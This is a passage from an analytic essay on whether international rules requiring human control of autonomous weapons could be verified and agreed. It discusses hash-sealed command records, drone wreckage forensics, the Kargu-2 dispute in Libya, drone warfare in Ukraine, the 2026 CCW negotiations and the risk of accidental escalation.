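Reading the code is more likely to expose a hidden mode, but an autonomous mode may need very little code. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out that a remotely controlled weapon may already find, identify and prioritise targets, then wait for a person to say "go". Removing the wait makes it autonomous. They consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no such option. An inspector would also learn little by finding that a weapon could attack alone after a small change,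 because the same is true of many weapons a treaty would permit.

Checking how an army has set its weapons is no easier, since the army can install different software once the inspectors leave. Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, adds that states want their weapons to remain "black boxes" to inspectors, and that examining large numbers of them one by one would soon overwhelm inspectors. An army could demonstrate what its weapons do without opening them up, but he warns that demonstrations leave a lot of room for deception.

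### Sealed records of human commands

Gubrud and Altmann, who wrote their paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, therefore propose checking attacks after they happen. Their treaty would require a person to select each target and order each attack, with an exception for supervised defences against incoming projectiles. Armies would have to keep evidence that a person made these decisions.

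The scheme relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single bit of the file gives a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, updated the scheme, which would work as follows:

1. The operator and the commander responsible for the attack identify themselves, perhaps with physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
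2. The control station records the video and data on the operator's screen, a view of her hands on the controls, and her commands. The recording runs from just before she selects the target until shortly after she orders the attack.
3. The army keeps this record. A "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are public, stores only the record's hash and the time of the command.
4. The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon. This box also stores the time when the weapon fires and a hash of the weapon's own data.
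5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the stored codes, either on regular visits or through a secure channel.
6. Months later, the organisation asks for the original record of a particular attack and calculates its hash again. If the result matches the stored code, nobody has altered the record since the attack.

Suppose the drone above the road fires a missile at the truck. The operator's glass box shows that she ordered the attack at 14:03:12, and the drone's box shows that it fired at 14:03:15. These times fit a human decision. If the drone had fired at 14:03:10, her command could not have caused the shot. If the drone's box held no code from the station, either the radio link failed or nobody at a registered station gave the order.

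The organisation could check attacks chosen at random or those that raise suspicion. Altmann suggests two warning signs: reactions that seem too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could control.

#### What the records would reveal

The scheme avoids much of the trade-off between catching violations and keeping secrets, because the army hands over a record only when it no longer matters to the fighting. Altmann expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year. Each code comes with a time, so unless the organisation protected the times as well, someone who stole its database might be able to work out how many attacks an army made and when. Gubrud and Altmann's claim that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish" therefore seems slightly too optimistic.

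An army would reveal more by disclosing a record, because inspectors would see how clear the drone's pictures are and how its operators work. Gubrud and Altmann want the state to be able to reveal only selected details. To allow this, the station would have to hash parts of the record separately, because a single hash can confirm only the complete file.

#### How an army could cheat

The simplest way to cheat would be to use unregistered weapons, which have no glass boxes. The victims might report an attack for which the organisation had no code, but they would still have to show who launched it. Altmann wants inspections of bases and observation of military exercises partly to make it harder to keep secret stocks.

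An army could also seal a false record. The hash shows only that nobody has changed the record since the attack, not that it was true to begin with. For example, software could choose the target and send the command through the station while an operator sat with her hands on the controls. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command, and claim only that the trail of evidence would be hard to forge or tamper with.

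An army with missing records might claim that the enemy had destroyed the control station, and sometimes this would be true. Jamming could also stop the code from reaching the weapon after a person had properly ordered the attack. The organisation would let cheats escape if it excused every missing record, and condemn honest armies if it excused none.

The scheme is weaker still for weapons that destroy themselves when they attack, such as loitering munitions. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station before impact, and that the station calculate both hashes. But then all the evidence comes from the attacker's own station, with no surviving glass box on the weapon to check it against.

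Random checks would still catch careless cheating. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that inspectors usually rely on statistically meaningful samples to check things they cannot count. Suppose an army makes 10,000 attacks and has no valid record for 100 of them. If inspectors ask for the records of 300 attacks chosen at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 100. Sampling works better for attacks than for weapons, because an army can replace the software on all its drones the night before an inspection but cannot go back and seal a record it did not make at the time.

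The scheme would work less well under the ICRC's proposed rules, which allow some autonomous attacks on military objects under supervision. A supervisor who lets an attack proceed gives no command that a computer could seal, so the record would have to show that she was at the console and that her veto was working.

### Monitoring the software or fixing it in place

Armies can change software after an inspection, so Lamberth and Scharre consider leaving monitors on military systems to alert inspectors to any new software. The monitors would not need to send inspectors the code, but someone would have to inspect the original version to know that it was acceptable. The alerts would also reveal when an army was updating its weapons. Lamberth and Scharre worry that a harmless improvement just before a conflict could set off an alert and make other states think that the army was breaking the treaty.

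An army could defeat the monitor by adding a second computer that the monitor did not cover. The army could also wait until the start of a war to commit its violation, when an alert would come too late to be of much use.

Another option is to store the permitted code in a form that nobody can rewrite, such as read-only memory or a chip built for a single task. The owner would have to replace the part to change the weapon's behaviour, which takes longer than a software update and leaves physical evidence. But armies could no longer correct faults quickly or respond to new enemy tactics. Inspectors would also have to open a sample of the weapons and know what the chip does, which would expose much the same secrets as reading the code.

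Even perfect hardware would not ensure that a person makes the decision. A chip could block a missile's release until the control station sends a command, but software at the station can send that command as easily as a person can.

### Limits on visible features and behaviour

Limits on a weapon's size, range or payload, or a ban on all small armed drones, would avoid the software problem. Gubrud and Altmann think a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, because inspectors can see whether a vehicle has room for people. They could also look for bomb bays and mounting points under the wings on aircraft. The inspected army would reveal little beyond the number and type of its vehicles.

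By 2024, however, Altmann considered it too late for a complete ban. About 40 countries had armed drones, and he did not expect them to give the drones up soon. Inspectors can also learn less from a drone's visible features than they used to. A large payload was once a reliable sign that a drone was for military use, Alwardt writes, but companies now build civilian drones to carry heavy loads too. An army can remove a weapon before an inspection and mount it again afterwards. A limit on visible features is therefore easiest to enforce on large, specialised aircraft and hardest on small civilian drones that anyone can arm.

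Checking compliance with rules about behaviour, such as how autonomous ships act near other vessels, requires even less access. But as Lamberth and Scharre note, a software update can change that behaviour quickly, so a system that follows the rules in peacetime may not follow them in war.

Alwardt suggests international rules of engagement that would restrict where armies may use unmanned weapons and slow down some machine decisions, although he finds no proven way to verify compliance. If the rules required a pause before each attack, an opponent might sometimes be able to tell that an army had skipped it. For example, if the required pause were thirty seconds and a drone struck a vehicle five seconds after the vehicle came out of a tunnel, the other side would have reason to complain. But observing the full pause wouldn't show that an operator had used the time to decide whether to attack.

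### Evidence left after an attack

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that investigators should use what they can recover or observe in battle. Their main source would be wreckage, which is plentiful because Ukraine and Russia have both fielded more than a million drones and lose large numbers of them. A recovered drone may still contain flight logs, images and video. Its parts also give clues:

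- If the drone seems unable to receive commands, it probably operated autonomously.
- If it has no chip designed for AI, it probably could not have done so.
- If it does have such a chip, the evidence is inconclusive, because a person may choose the target and leave only the final approach to the drone.

A missing chip is weaker evidence than it seems, since Kallenborn himself writes that a simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming skills. Hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves. An army could also put a radio receiver on an autonomous drone and never use it. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators often know their parts less well than those of commercial drones.

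Examining captured drones does not require their owner's consent. An enemy will examine them for its own purposes anyway, so this check exposes few extra secrets. But the enemy has a motive to accuse the owner of breaking the rules, so other governments may not trust its findings unless independent investigators can examine the same wreckage.

Kallenborn's other clues are speed and scale. A drone that reacts faster than any person may be acting without human control, and hundreds of drones adapting together probably do not each have an operator. An army could hide its drones' speed by adding a delay. It could also send many drones along routes people planned beforehand, although they would then adapt less to events.

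A test of the Kargu, a small Turkish attack drone, shows why the number of drones in an attack is an uncertain guide to whether a human controlled them. A single operator controlled the swarm, according to Defence Industry Europe's *STM conducts Türkiye’s first live-ammunition swarm UAV test*. The drones flew to the area by themselves, split into groups assigned to three targets, and attacked all three on one command. An observer on the ground could reasonably have concluded that no person was controlling so many drones. In fact a person had ordered the attack, though the order alone doesn't establish whether that person had looked at each target.

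### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known accusation that an autonomous weapon attacked people involves an earlier use of the same family of drones. The Kargu-2 has four rotors and dives on its target. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself using a camera and object-recognition software. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described how the Tripoli government's forces, with Turkish support, had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020.

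The panel reported that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down and "remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel's sentence about this programming has no footnote, although its paragraph refers to an annex on the Kargu-2. An earlier footnote in the same account lists confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analysis and social media.

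Some journalists took this to mean that a drone had attacked people without human control. The headline of the New York Times' article, *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), was more cautious. The panel's description of how the weapons were programmed is evidence about their settings, but the panel did not identify an attack in which the radio link was off and no person had chosen the target. Because of the word "or", a reader can't even tell whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely controlled drone struck a particular convoy.

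The Turkish denials were mostly about procedure. Ismail Demir, head of Turkey's defence industry agency, said the armed forces had clear rules for issuing the final order, so there was "no possibility" of such an attack, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. The chief executive of STM, which makes the drone, said an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack until the drone carries it out, as EurAsian Times reported, citing an interview with Nikkei Asia. Both claims could be true of Turkish practice without showing what happened in Libya. According to Kallenborn, Demir also acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology.

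STM's advertising does not resolve the matter either. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case published by the ICRC, reprints an analysis from the technology site The Verge that quotes STM as claiming the drone used machine learning to respond to targets such as vehicles and people. In a 2025 press release, STM called a newer Kargu with a seeker for radio signals "fully autonomous". But a manufacturer has reasons to exaggerate, and a claim about what a drone can do does not show how an army used an earlier version in 2020.

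The experts The Verge interviewed disagreed about what the panel's wording implied. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was." He also noted that the fighting had involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it harder to tell which weapon caused any deaths.

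Wreckage alone would probably not have settled the dispute. It could show that a drone was a Kargu-2, but that model also has a manual mode and therefore needs a receiver, so investigators could not look for Kallenborn's strongest sign of autonomy, the lack of one. Judging the drones' reaction speed would have required sensors near soldiers who were fleeing under fire.

Sealed records might have helped if both sides had kept them, because the records could show whether a control station had sent a command before each strike. But Libya was under an arms embargo, and a government that had brought in the drones illegally would have been very unlikely to register them with inspectors.

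The panel's table of embargo violations lists the Kargu-2 as military equipment transferred by Turkey and identified on 27 May 2020. Outsiders could therefore tell that a forbidden drone was in Libya, but not who had chosen its targets. A ban on the drone itself would have been much easier to verify than a rule about how its operators used it.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

Some parts of the record scheme already exist. Altmann writes that armed forces routinely record remotely controlled attacks and that software for calculating hashes is widely used. He expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. But in 2024 he wrote that engineers still had to develop and test the glass boxes and their communication with inspectors, and that nobody had systematically studied the possible ways of cheating. He suggested starting with simulations and then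 testing real hardware with the help of states, as Britain and Norway did in their joint work on checking nuclear disarmament.

Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, already identifies drone parts and where they came from. Kallenborn wants more research on how to tell from a drone's remains whether it could operate autonomously, which is harder.

Much of the technical work on AI agreements in 2025 was about large AI models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assesses ideas such as limiting the speed of connections between chips, and calls research on verification "nascent". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks for models that companies develop and run at large scale. It notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, so a drone's targeting software could escape checks that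 focus on large computing centres.

Fujimoto and Benz nevertheless propose monitoring the computing power that armed forces use to develop AI. They suspect that computing power indicates danger better in military systems than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test. The hypothesis may hold for systems that help plan a campaign. It seems less likely to hold for small autonomous weapons, because a hobbyist can build one and, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, using a trained model takes far less computing power than training it.

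Whistleblowing may be more useful than technical methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblower programmes could help verify many kinds of rules, and Gubrud and Altmann would require soldiers and citizens to report violations. A programmer or drone operator may know that nobody approves the attacks even when outsiders can't tell by examining the weapon. But people can report only what they have seen, and reporting it during a war could put them in great danger.

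### What inspectors could establish

Frank Kendall (2026), a former US Air Force secretary, sees no way to create an enforceable regime for autonomous weapons, partly because he cannot draw a line between existing weapons that people accept and those that a treaty would ban. His doubts are justified if inspectors must certify in advance that a weapon will never attack by itself, but less convincing if the aim is to catch some violations afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann expect that the most powerful autonomous weapons, such as swarms designed to destroy major weapon systems, would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. Inspectors are much less likely to notice a small team changing the software on commercial drones.

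With current methods, outsiders can check whether a state has a visible type of weapon, and can sometimes find strong evidence that a particular drone acted autonomously. They cannot prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode or that its owner will keep that mode switched off. If states adopted sealed records and the equipment worked, outsiders could also check whether an army had a consistent, unaltered record of a human command for each attack they examined. This would make large-scale cheating harder, especially with weapons that survive their attacks.

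Even a genuine record would show only what was on the operator's screen and how long she had before she pressed the button, not whether she had thought about her decision. Inspectors could use such records to spot an army whose operators approved every target within two seconds. But if the operator had the picture for a full minute, inspectors could not tell from the record whether she had considered that the truck might be carrying villagers or had simply trusted the label.

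## Whether states will accept limits on a weapon they value

Armies have seldom obeyed rules against weapons they badly needed, and outsiders could detect only some violations of a rule requiring human control. The prospects for such a rule therefore depend on what armies would lose by involving a person in each decision to attack. The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence on this, because both sides attack with huge numbers of cheap drones and jam the radio links between the other side's drones and their operators.

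### Jamming and last-stage guidance

Most small attack drones in this war send video by radio to a pilot, who steers the drone into its target. The link tends to fail just before impact, because trees and buildings block the signal as the drone descends and vehicles worth attacking often carry jammers. A pilot who loses the video 300 metres from a moving truck will usually miss it.

Last-stage guidance, or terminal guidance, lets a small computer on the drone finish the attack:

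1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and finds it on the screen.
2. He marks it, and the software stores what that patch of the picture looks like.
3. In every new video frame, the software looks for the closest match and steers to keep it in the centre.
4. If the link fails, the drone carries on, because the camera and computer are both on board.

The software only follows a patch of the picture and does not have to recognise a truck, so a cheap computer is enough. But the software can start following a similar vehicle nearby or lose the target in smoke.

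A person still selects the target but may be unable to call off the attack afterwards. If the operator of the drone above the road marks the truck and then sees villagers climbing out of it, he can stop the attack only while the link works. He loses much less control than if the drone chose a truck for itself, and he loses it for seconds rather than hours.

The military benefit of autonomy seems large. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a report for the think tank CSIS, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would use one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven. Even if the guidance made each drone a fifth more expensive, the cost of a hit would fall by about three quarters.

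These figures do not come from a controlled comparison. Crews may save their guided drones for targets they expect to hit, and the companies that sell guidance have a strong incentive to emphasize successful flights. But guidance would still be worth having if the effect were half as large.

Guided drones were nevertheless rare in the years for which figures exist. Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among the nearly 2 million that Ukraine acquired in 2024, or about 0.5 per cent. In July 2025 the manufacturer Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year, enough for less than 1 per cent of the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones that Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy. Other companies also sell guidance, so the total share of guided drones was higher, and it has probably grown since.

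### Who still picks the target

On both sides, a person seems to pick most targets, and exceptions are hard to confirm. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, and published details of the computer inside it. But the agency has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as lawless, and a drone would need a powerful computer even for last-stage guidance alone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have already been used in some conflicts. They may be right, but the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya showed that a drone's ability to attack alone doesn't prove that it has done so.

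Jamming doesn't always lead armies to remove people from the decision, either. Since 2024 both armies have flown drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. Nobody can jam the fibre, so the pilot sees a clear picture until impact. The spool is heavy, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. Despite these drawbacks, two armies at war have spent heavily on a technology that keeps a human in the loop.

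The shortage of pilots is another reason to automate, but mainly to automate flying. Suppose a pilot needs twenty minutes to fly each drone to its target, so he can make 24 attacks in an eight-hour shift. If the drones fly themselves and he spends one minute looking at each picture before approving or refusing the attack, he can decide on 480. Removing the need for his approval as well would help only if targets appeared faster than one a minute for each operator, as they might in an attack by a large swarm.

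The need to respond within seconds is the strongest reason for leaving a person out, because even trained people cannot react in a third of a second. That speed is needed mostly for shooting down missiles, shells and other drones, which the main treaty proposals would still allow under supervision. Attacking a supply truck is rarely so urgent. A rocket launcher that fires and drives away may be gone in a few minutes, which is a reason to get its picture to an operator quickly.

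An army could therefore keep much of what it gains from autonomy under a rule that a person must select each target. It could not send drones to search for targets beyond the reach of radio or cable, and it would respond more slowly to a swarm. Both losses would matter to an outnumbered army, and a commander whose drones already finish attacks by themselves may see little harm in a software update that lets them start attacks too.

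### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Russia and Ukraine are in an arms race. Each new jammer leads the other side to seek drones that resist it, and each side copies what works. But they are at war and would do the same with any useful weapon.

In peacetime, the United States has the most visible programme. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which has a year to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command he announced that month. He named it after the battle of 1415, in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army in expensive armour, to draw a comparison with cheap drones that destroy costly tanks and ships.

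*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable that the project's leaders issued on 30 November. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach a first working capability by 1 October. According to the memo, the command should "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", meaning that American weapons should cost less than what they destroy. The mission, as Vincent quotes it, does not mention whether people will approve attacks.

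Much still depends on Congress. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, the president can create the command himself, but the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may require a new law. A Senate defence bill would create a similar command with its own budget line. Until Congress acts, the army, navy and air force will keep most of the money for buying weapons.

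American spending on drones is not the same as spending on weapons that need no human approval. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, and about $9.4 billion of this was for "unmanned and remotely operated" aircraft. A remotely operated aircraft has a pilot who is not on board. Greenberg Traurig lists six kinds of system that the army wants to field faster by fiscal 2028. They include autonomous fires (artillery and missiles) and combat vehicles, but also machines that clear obstacles and boats that deliver supplies, which can be fully autonomous without selecting targets.

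China reveals much less. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025 it displayed uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots, but spectators could not see how any of them would choose a target. The United States cites China's numbers as a reason to build its own drones. It did so in 2023 when it launched the Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of a report in the Guardian, also lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany as developers of weapons that use AI.

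"Arms race" fairly describes the competition in drones, and probably the competition in guidance software. The evidence for a race to remove human approval is weaker. The Pentagon's new targeting principles describe future systems that start actions while people only monitor them, and American officials have long worried that a rival might be more willing to delegate decisions to machines. But nobody has shown that China or Russia has given up human approval on a large scale, or that the United States has done so in response. Because rivals can't see each other's software settings, either side could start such a race merely because it suspects the other of removing human approval.

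### From 2014 to the experts' report

Diplomats have been discussing these weapons while the technology has moved from prototypes to products. The CCW's members held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal expert group. In 2019 they adopted guiding principles affirming that the laws of war apply and that people remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons. After one early round of talks, Reaching Critical Will complained in *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* that the two countries had objected even to naming human control as a critical issue for discussion.

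In 2023 the members told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both agree to this wording. The group met for thirty days over three years and adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026.

The report defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said for the record before the report was adopted that the group had rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A gun turret with an autonomous mode would therefore seem to count even if its owner never uses that mode. This avoids one problem with inspecting weapons, because the owner cannot escape the definition by promising not to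 use the mode. The definition also covers many weapons that armies already have, which makes states more careful about the requirements in the rest of the text.

### What the report says about human control

The central passage is paragraph 36. Days before the end, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described what the draft of this paragraph contained:

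- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful;
- limits on the scale of an operation, the type of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks;
- assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

None of these points requires a person to approve each attack. Like the American directive, the draft let commanders exercise control mostly by setting limits in advance.

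The final report still requires "control and human judgment", in the words the chair and several delegations used. Earlier drafts said "human judgement and control", and the new order matters slightly because "human" no longer precedes both nouns. Human Rights Watch had asked states to attach the word to both. Greece, according to a United Nations transcript, preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because it thought the text made clear that people exercise the control. The chair told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the report also specifies how people exercise this control and requires that they can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

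The last negotiations removed a good deal. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that:

- deleted references to the design and development of weapons;
- narrowed the law covered from all international law to the laws of war;
- cut the reference to ethical considerations;
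- dropped the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that a requirement for people to review targets selected by artificial intelligence was also removed. If the report is accurate, this was the most important change. Depending on its wording, the requirement could have put a human in the loop for every target that software proposes and made weapons like the Harpy illegal.

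Without the reference to traceability, a future treaty could still require sealed records of human commands, but its drafters could no longer claim that states had already accepted the idea.

Governments then explained how little the remaining text would bind them. Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. It added that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code. Russia repeated to the preparatory meeting that each state should decide how people control the weapons. Austria, which wants a treaty, said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that the result was well below its expectations, but it still wanted to use the result as a basis for negotiations.

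In a notice by the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026), Italy's mission in Geneva was more optimistic, calling the agreement a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical division. This is partly right, since the talks had moved past objections to even discussing human control, and every CCW member accepted it in the text. But they could all accept it because the text lets each state decide what human control means. States have agreed to the principle but still refuse the details that would require them to give something up.

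### The vote in New York

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, works by majority vote. In autumn 2026 it approved a resolution on autonomous weapons with the support of 163 states. According to A News, the ICRC described the resolution as a call "to negotiate an instrument".

A year earlier, 156 states had voted for a similar resolution in the same committee and five had voted against it. The majority has therefore grown since 2025. The United States, which has the largest defence budget, supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but voted against the 2025 one, as did Russia.

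The resolution is not binding, so a government gives up very little by voting for it. Other counts of support are lower. Human Rights Watch reported in September that 76 states backed negotiations on binding rules, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 members. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the November conference, gives about 100 states in favour of binding rules soon. By any of these counts, which measure slightly different things, a majority of CCW members probably wanted a treaty, but the CCW requires more than a majority to adopt one.

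### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Before the Review Conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states negotiate a binding protocol to the CCW by 2028. On the first day Russia blocked the agenda, and its objections over procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the week:

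- By Thursday evening, delegations had put the proposal's main terms in square brackets, which mark text that someone disputes. "Consider and formulate" stood as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During the night this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
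- At about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Delegates adopted this last version. The expert group now has two years to work out an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

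Løvold, who works with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. According to Antena 3, diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of obstructing the talks in bad faith but said the American delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept. The two accounts are compatible, because Løvold says that Russia objected to the final words, while Washington had been weakening the text earlier and did not want to commit to a binding protocol. The United States also told the conference that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons that week.

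The positions of other countries are less clear. Antena 3 reports that European and NATO states, Ukraine, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one, but it also lists Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye, all NATO members, among the opponents of new binding law. Perhaps some of these four preferred a non-binding agreement but would not have blocked a protocol. Türkiye, at least, had said in September that the experts' work should not lead to a binding treaty.

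Ukraine's openness is surprising because it has more reason than almost any other state to want better drones. It may expect that a protocol would still allow last-stage guidance, or it may be unwilling to side with Russia on anything. China's openness is easier to explain. In 2018 it told the expert group that the weapons of concern are those that nobody can switch off once they start, that kill indiscriminately and that learn beyond what people expect. Few armies want such a weapon. A state can support a ban on it and still build drones that select their own targets, provided someone can turn them off.

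### What consensus did to the text

Under the CCW's practice, any one of the 128 members can block a decision, which favours the states most content with no decision. The expert group's mandate was ending, so states that wanted a treaty risked having no further talks. Russia, which says that existing law is enough, could accept that outcome more easily. The states that wanted a treaty therefore made nearly all the concessions on the last night.

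Russia may have accepted an instrument and a date to keep the talks in the CCW. It had told the preparatory meeting that the CCW was the best place for them and that holding them elsewhere would be counterproductive. If the conference had ended without agreement, many states would have immediately taken the subject to a forum where Russia has no veto.

Officials and campaigners judged the outcome differently. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called it a significant achievement. She said the path to a binding instrument was still open, although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Thöni, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, expects the two years to clarify which weapons the laws of war prohibit and which states can regulate.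 Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told reporters, probably rightly, that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can still lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. But that mandate named a convention as the goal, while the CCW's names only an instrument. The experts must reach consensus on whether the instrument will be binding, so Russia or the United States can wait until 2028 and refuse then.

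### Consensus or a treaty without the major powers

States that want binding rules can keep working within the CCW or write a treaty elsewhere. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed to procedural options in case consensus failed. InfoCom reports that observers and former military officers want states to prepare for a process outside the current framework, and Løvold thinks serious governments now have no other choice.

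The best argument for staying in the CCW talks is that the states that own the weapons take part in them. If Russia, the United States, China and Israel accepted even a narrow rule, such as requiring every autonomous weapon to be able to shut itself down after a fixed time, it would change how the largest armed forces build their drones. A stricter treaty that none of them signed would leave those drones as they are. A country threatened by Russia would also gain little assurance from a treaty that Russia had not joined. The CCW has succeeded in banning blinding lasers, though armies had little use for them. It has not restricted another type of weapon since the mid-1990s, and it added its last protocol, on clearing unexploded munitions, in 2003.

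Supporters of a separate treaty can point to the Arms Trade Treaty, which Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked in March 2013 at a conference that required consensus. The UN General Assembly adopted the same text a few days later by 154 votes to 3. States also negotiated the treaties on mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. A separate treaty could include what the CCW draft left out, above all the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

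A treaty without the major powers would also matter more than a battleship treaty without the main navies would have, because far more countries can build autonomous weapons. Many of the hundred or so states that might join will otherwise buy or build such weapons in the next decade, and some make the parts. The treaty could still keep the weapons out of these states' armies and police forces.

Members of a separate treaty might leave when they feel threatened, as countries bordering Russia did with the mine ban. The states most likely to face a Russian drone attack would have the least reason to join. The treaty would also give the major powers an excuse to stop negotiating in the CCW.

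States can partly avoid choosing between the CCW and a separate treaty. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* objects to treating a binding treaty or nothing as the only options, and SIPRI (2025) described governments as having to balance binding rules, political commitments and new frameworks. Governments could spend the two years in the CCW while drafting a treaty text with whoever is willing. If the CCW produced a protocol in 2028, they would have lost little. If it didn't, they could put their own text to a vote. The prospect of that vote is also one of the few ways they can put pressure on states that can block agreement in the CCW.

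## Whether removing humans makes war more likely to start or spread by accident

Russia and the United States can block a treaty they dislike, but neither wants a war its leaders did not choose. If autonomous weapons make such a war more likely, rivals have a selfish reason to accept limits. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, consider the danger serious enough to help justify a ban. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks leaders' own caution may prevent much of this danger.

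### How a false alarm could become a battle

Altmann and Sauer imagine two rivals in a severe crisis, each with a swarm of armed drones close to the other's. A swarm that waits for a person to approve each response will lose to one that does not, so each side lets its software evade or shoot back within a fraction of a second. Then a sensor mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, or a drone on the other side malfunctions and swerves. One swarm responds, and the other side's software treats the response as an attack.

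Suppose one army programs its drones to spread out when a radar locks on to them. Another army programs its drones to lock on to anything that comes close, and to fire if three drones approach at once. Each rule is a sensible precaution. But if a radar locks on to the first swarm by mistake, the swarm spreads out, three of its drones move towards the second swarm, and the second swarm fires. Neither army could have tested for this beforehand, because it would have needed the other's software.

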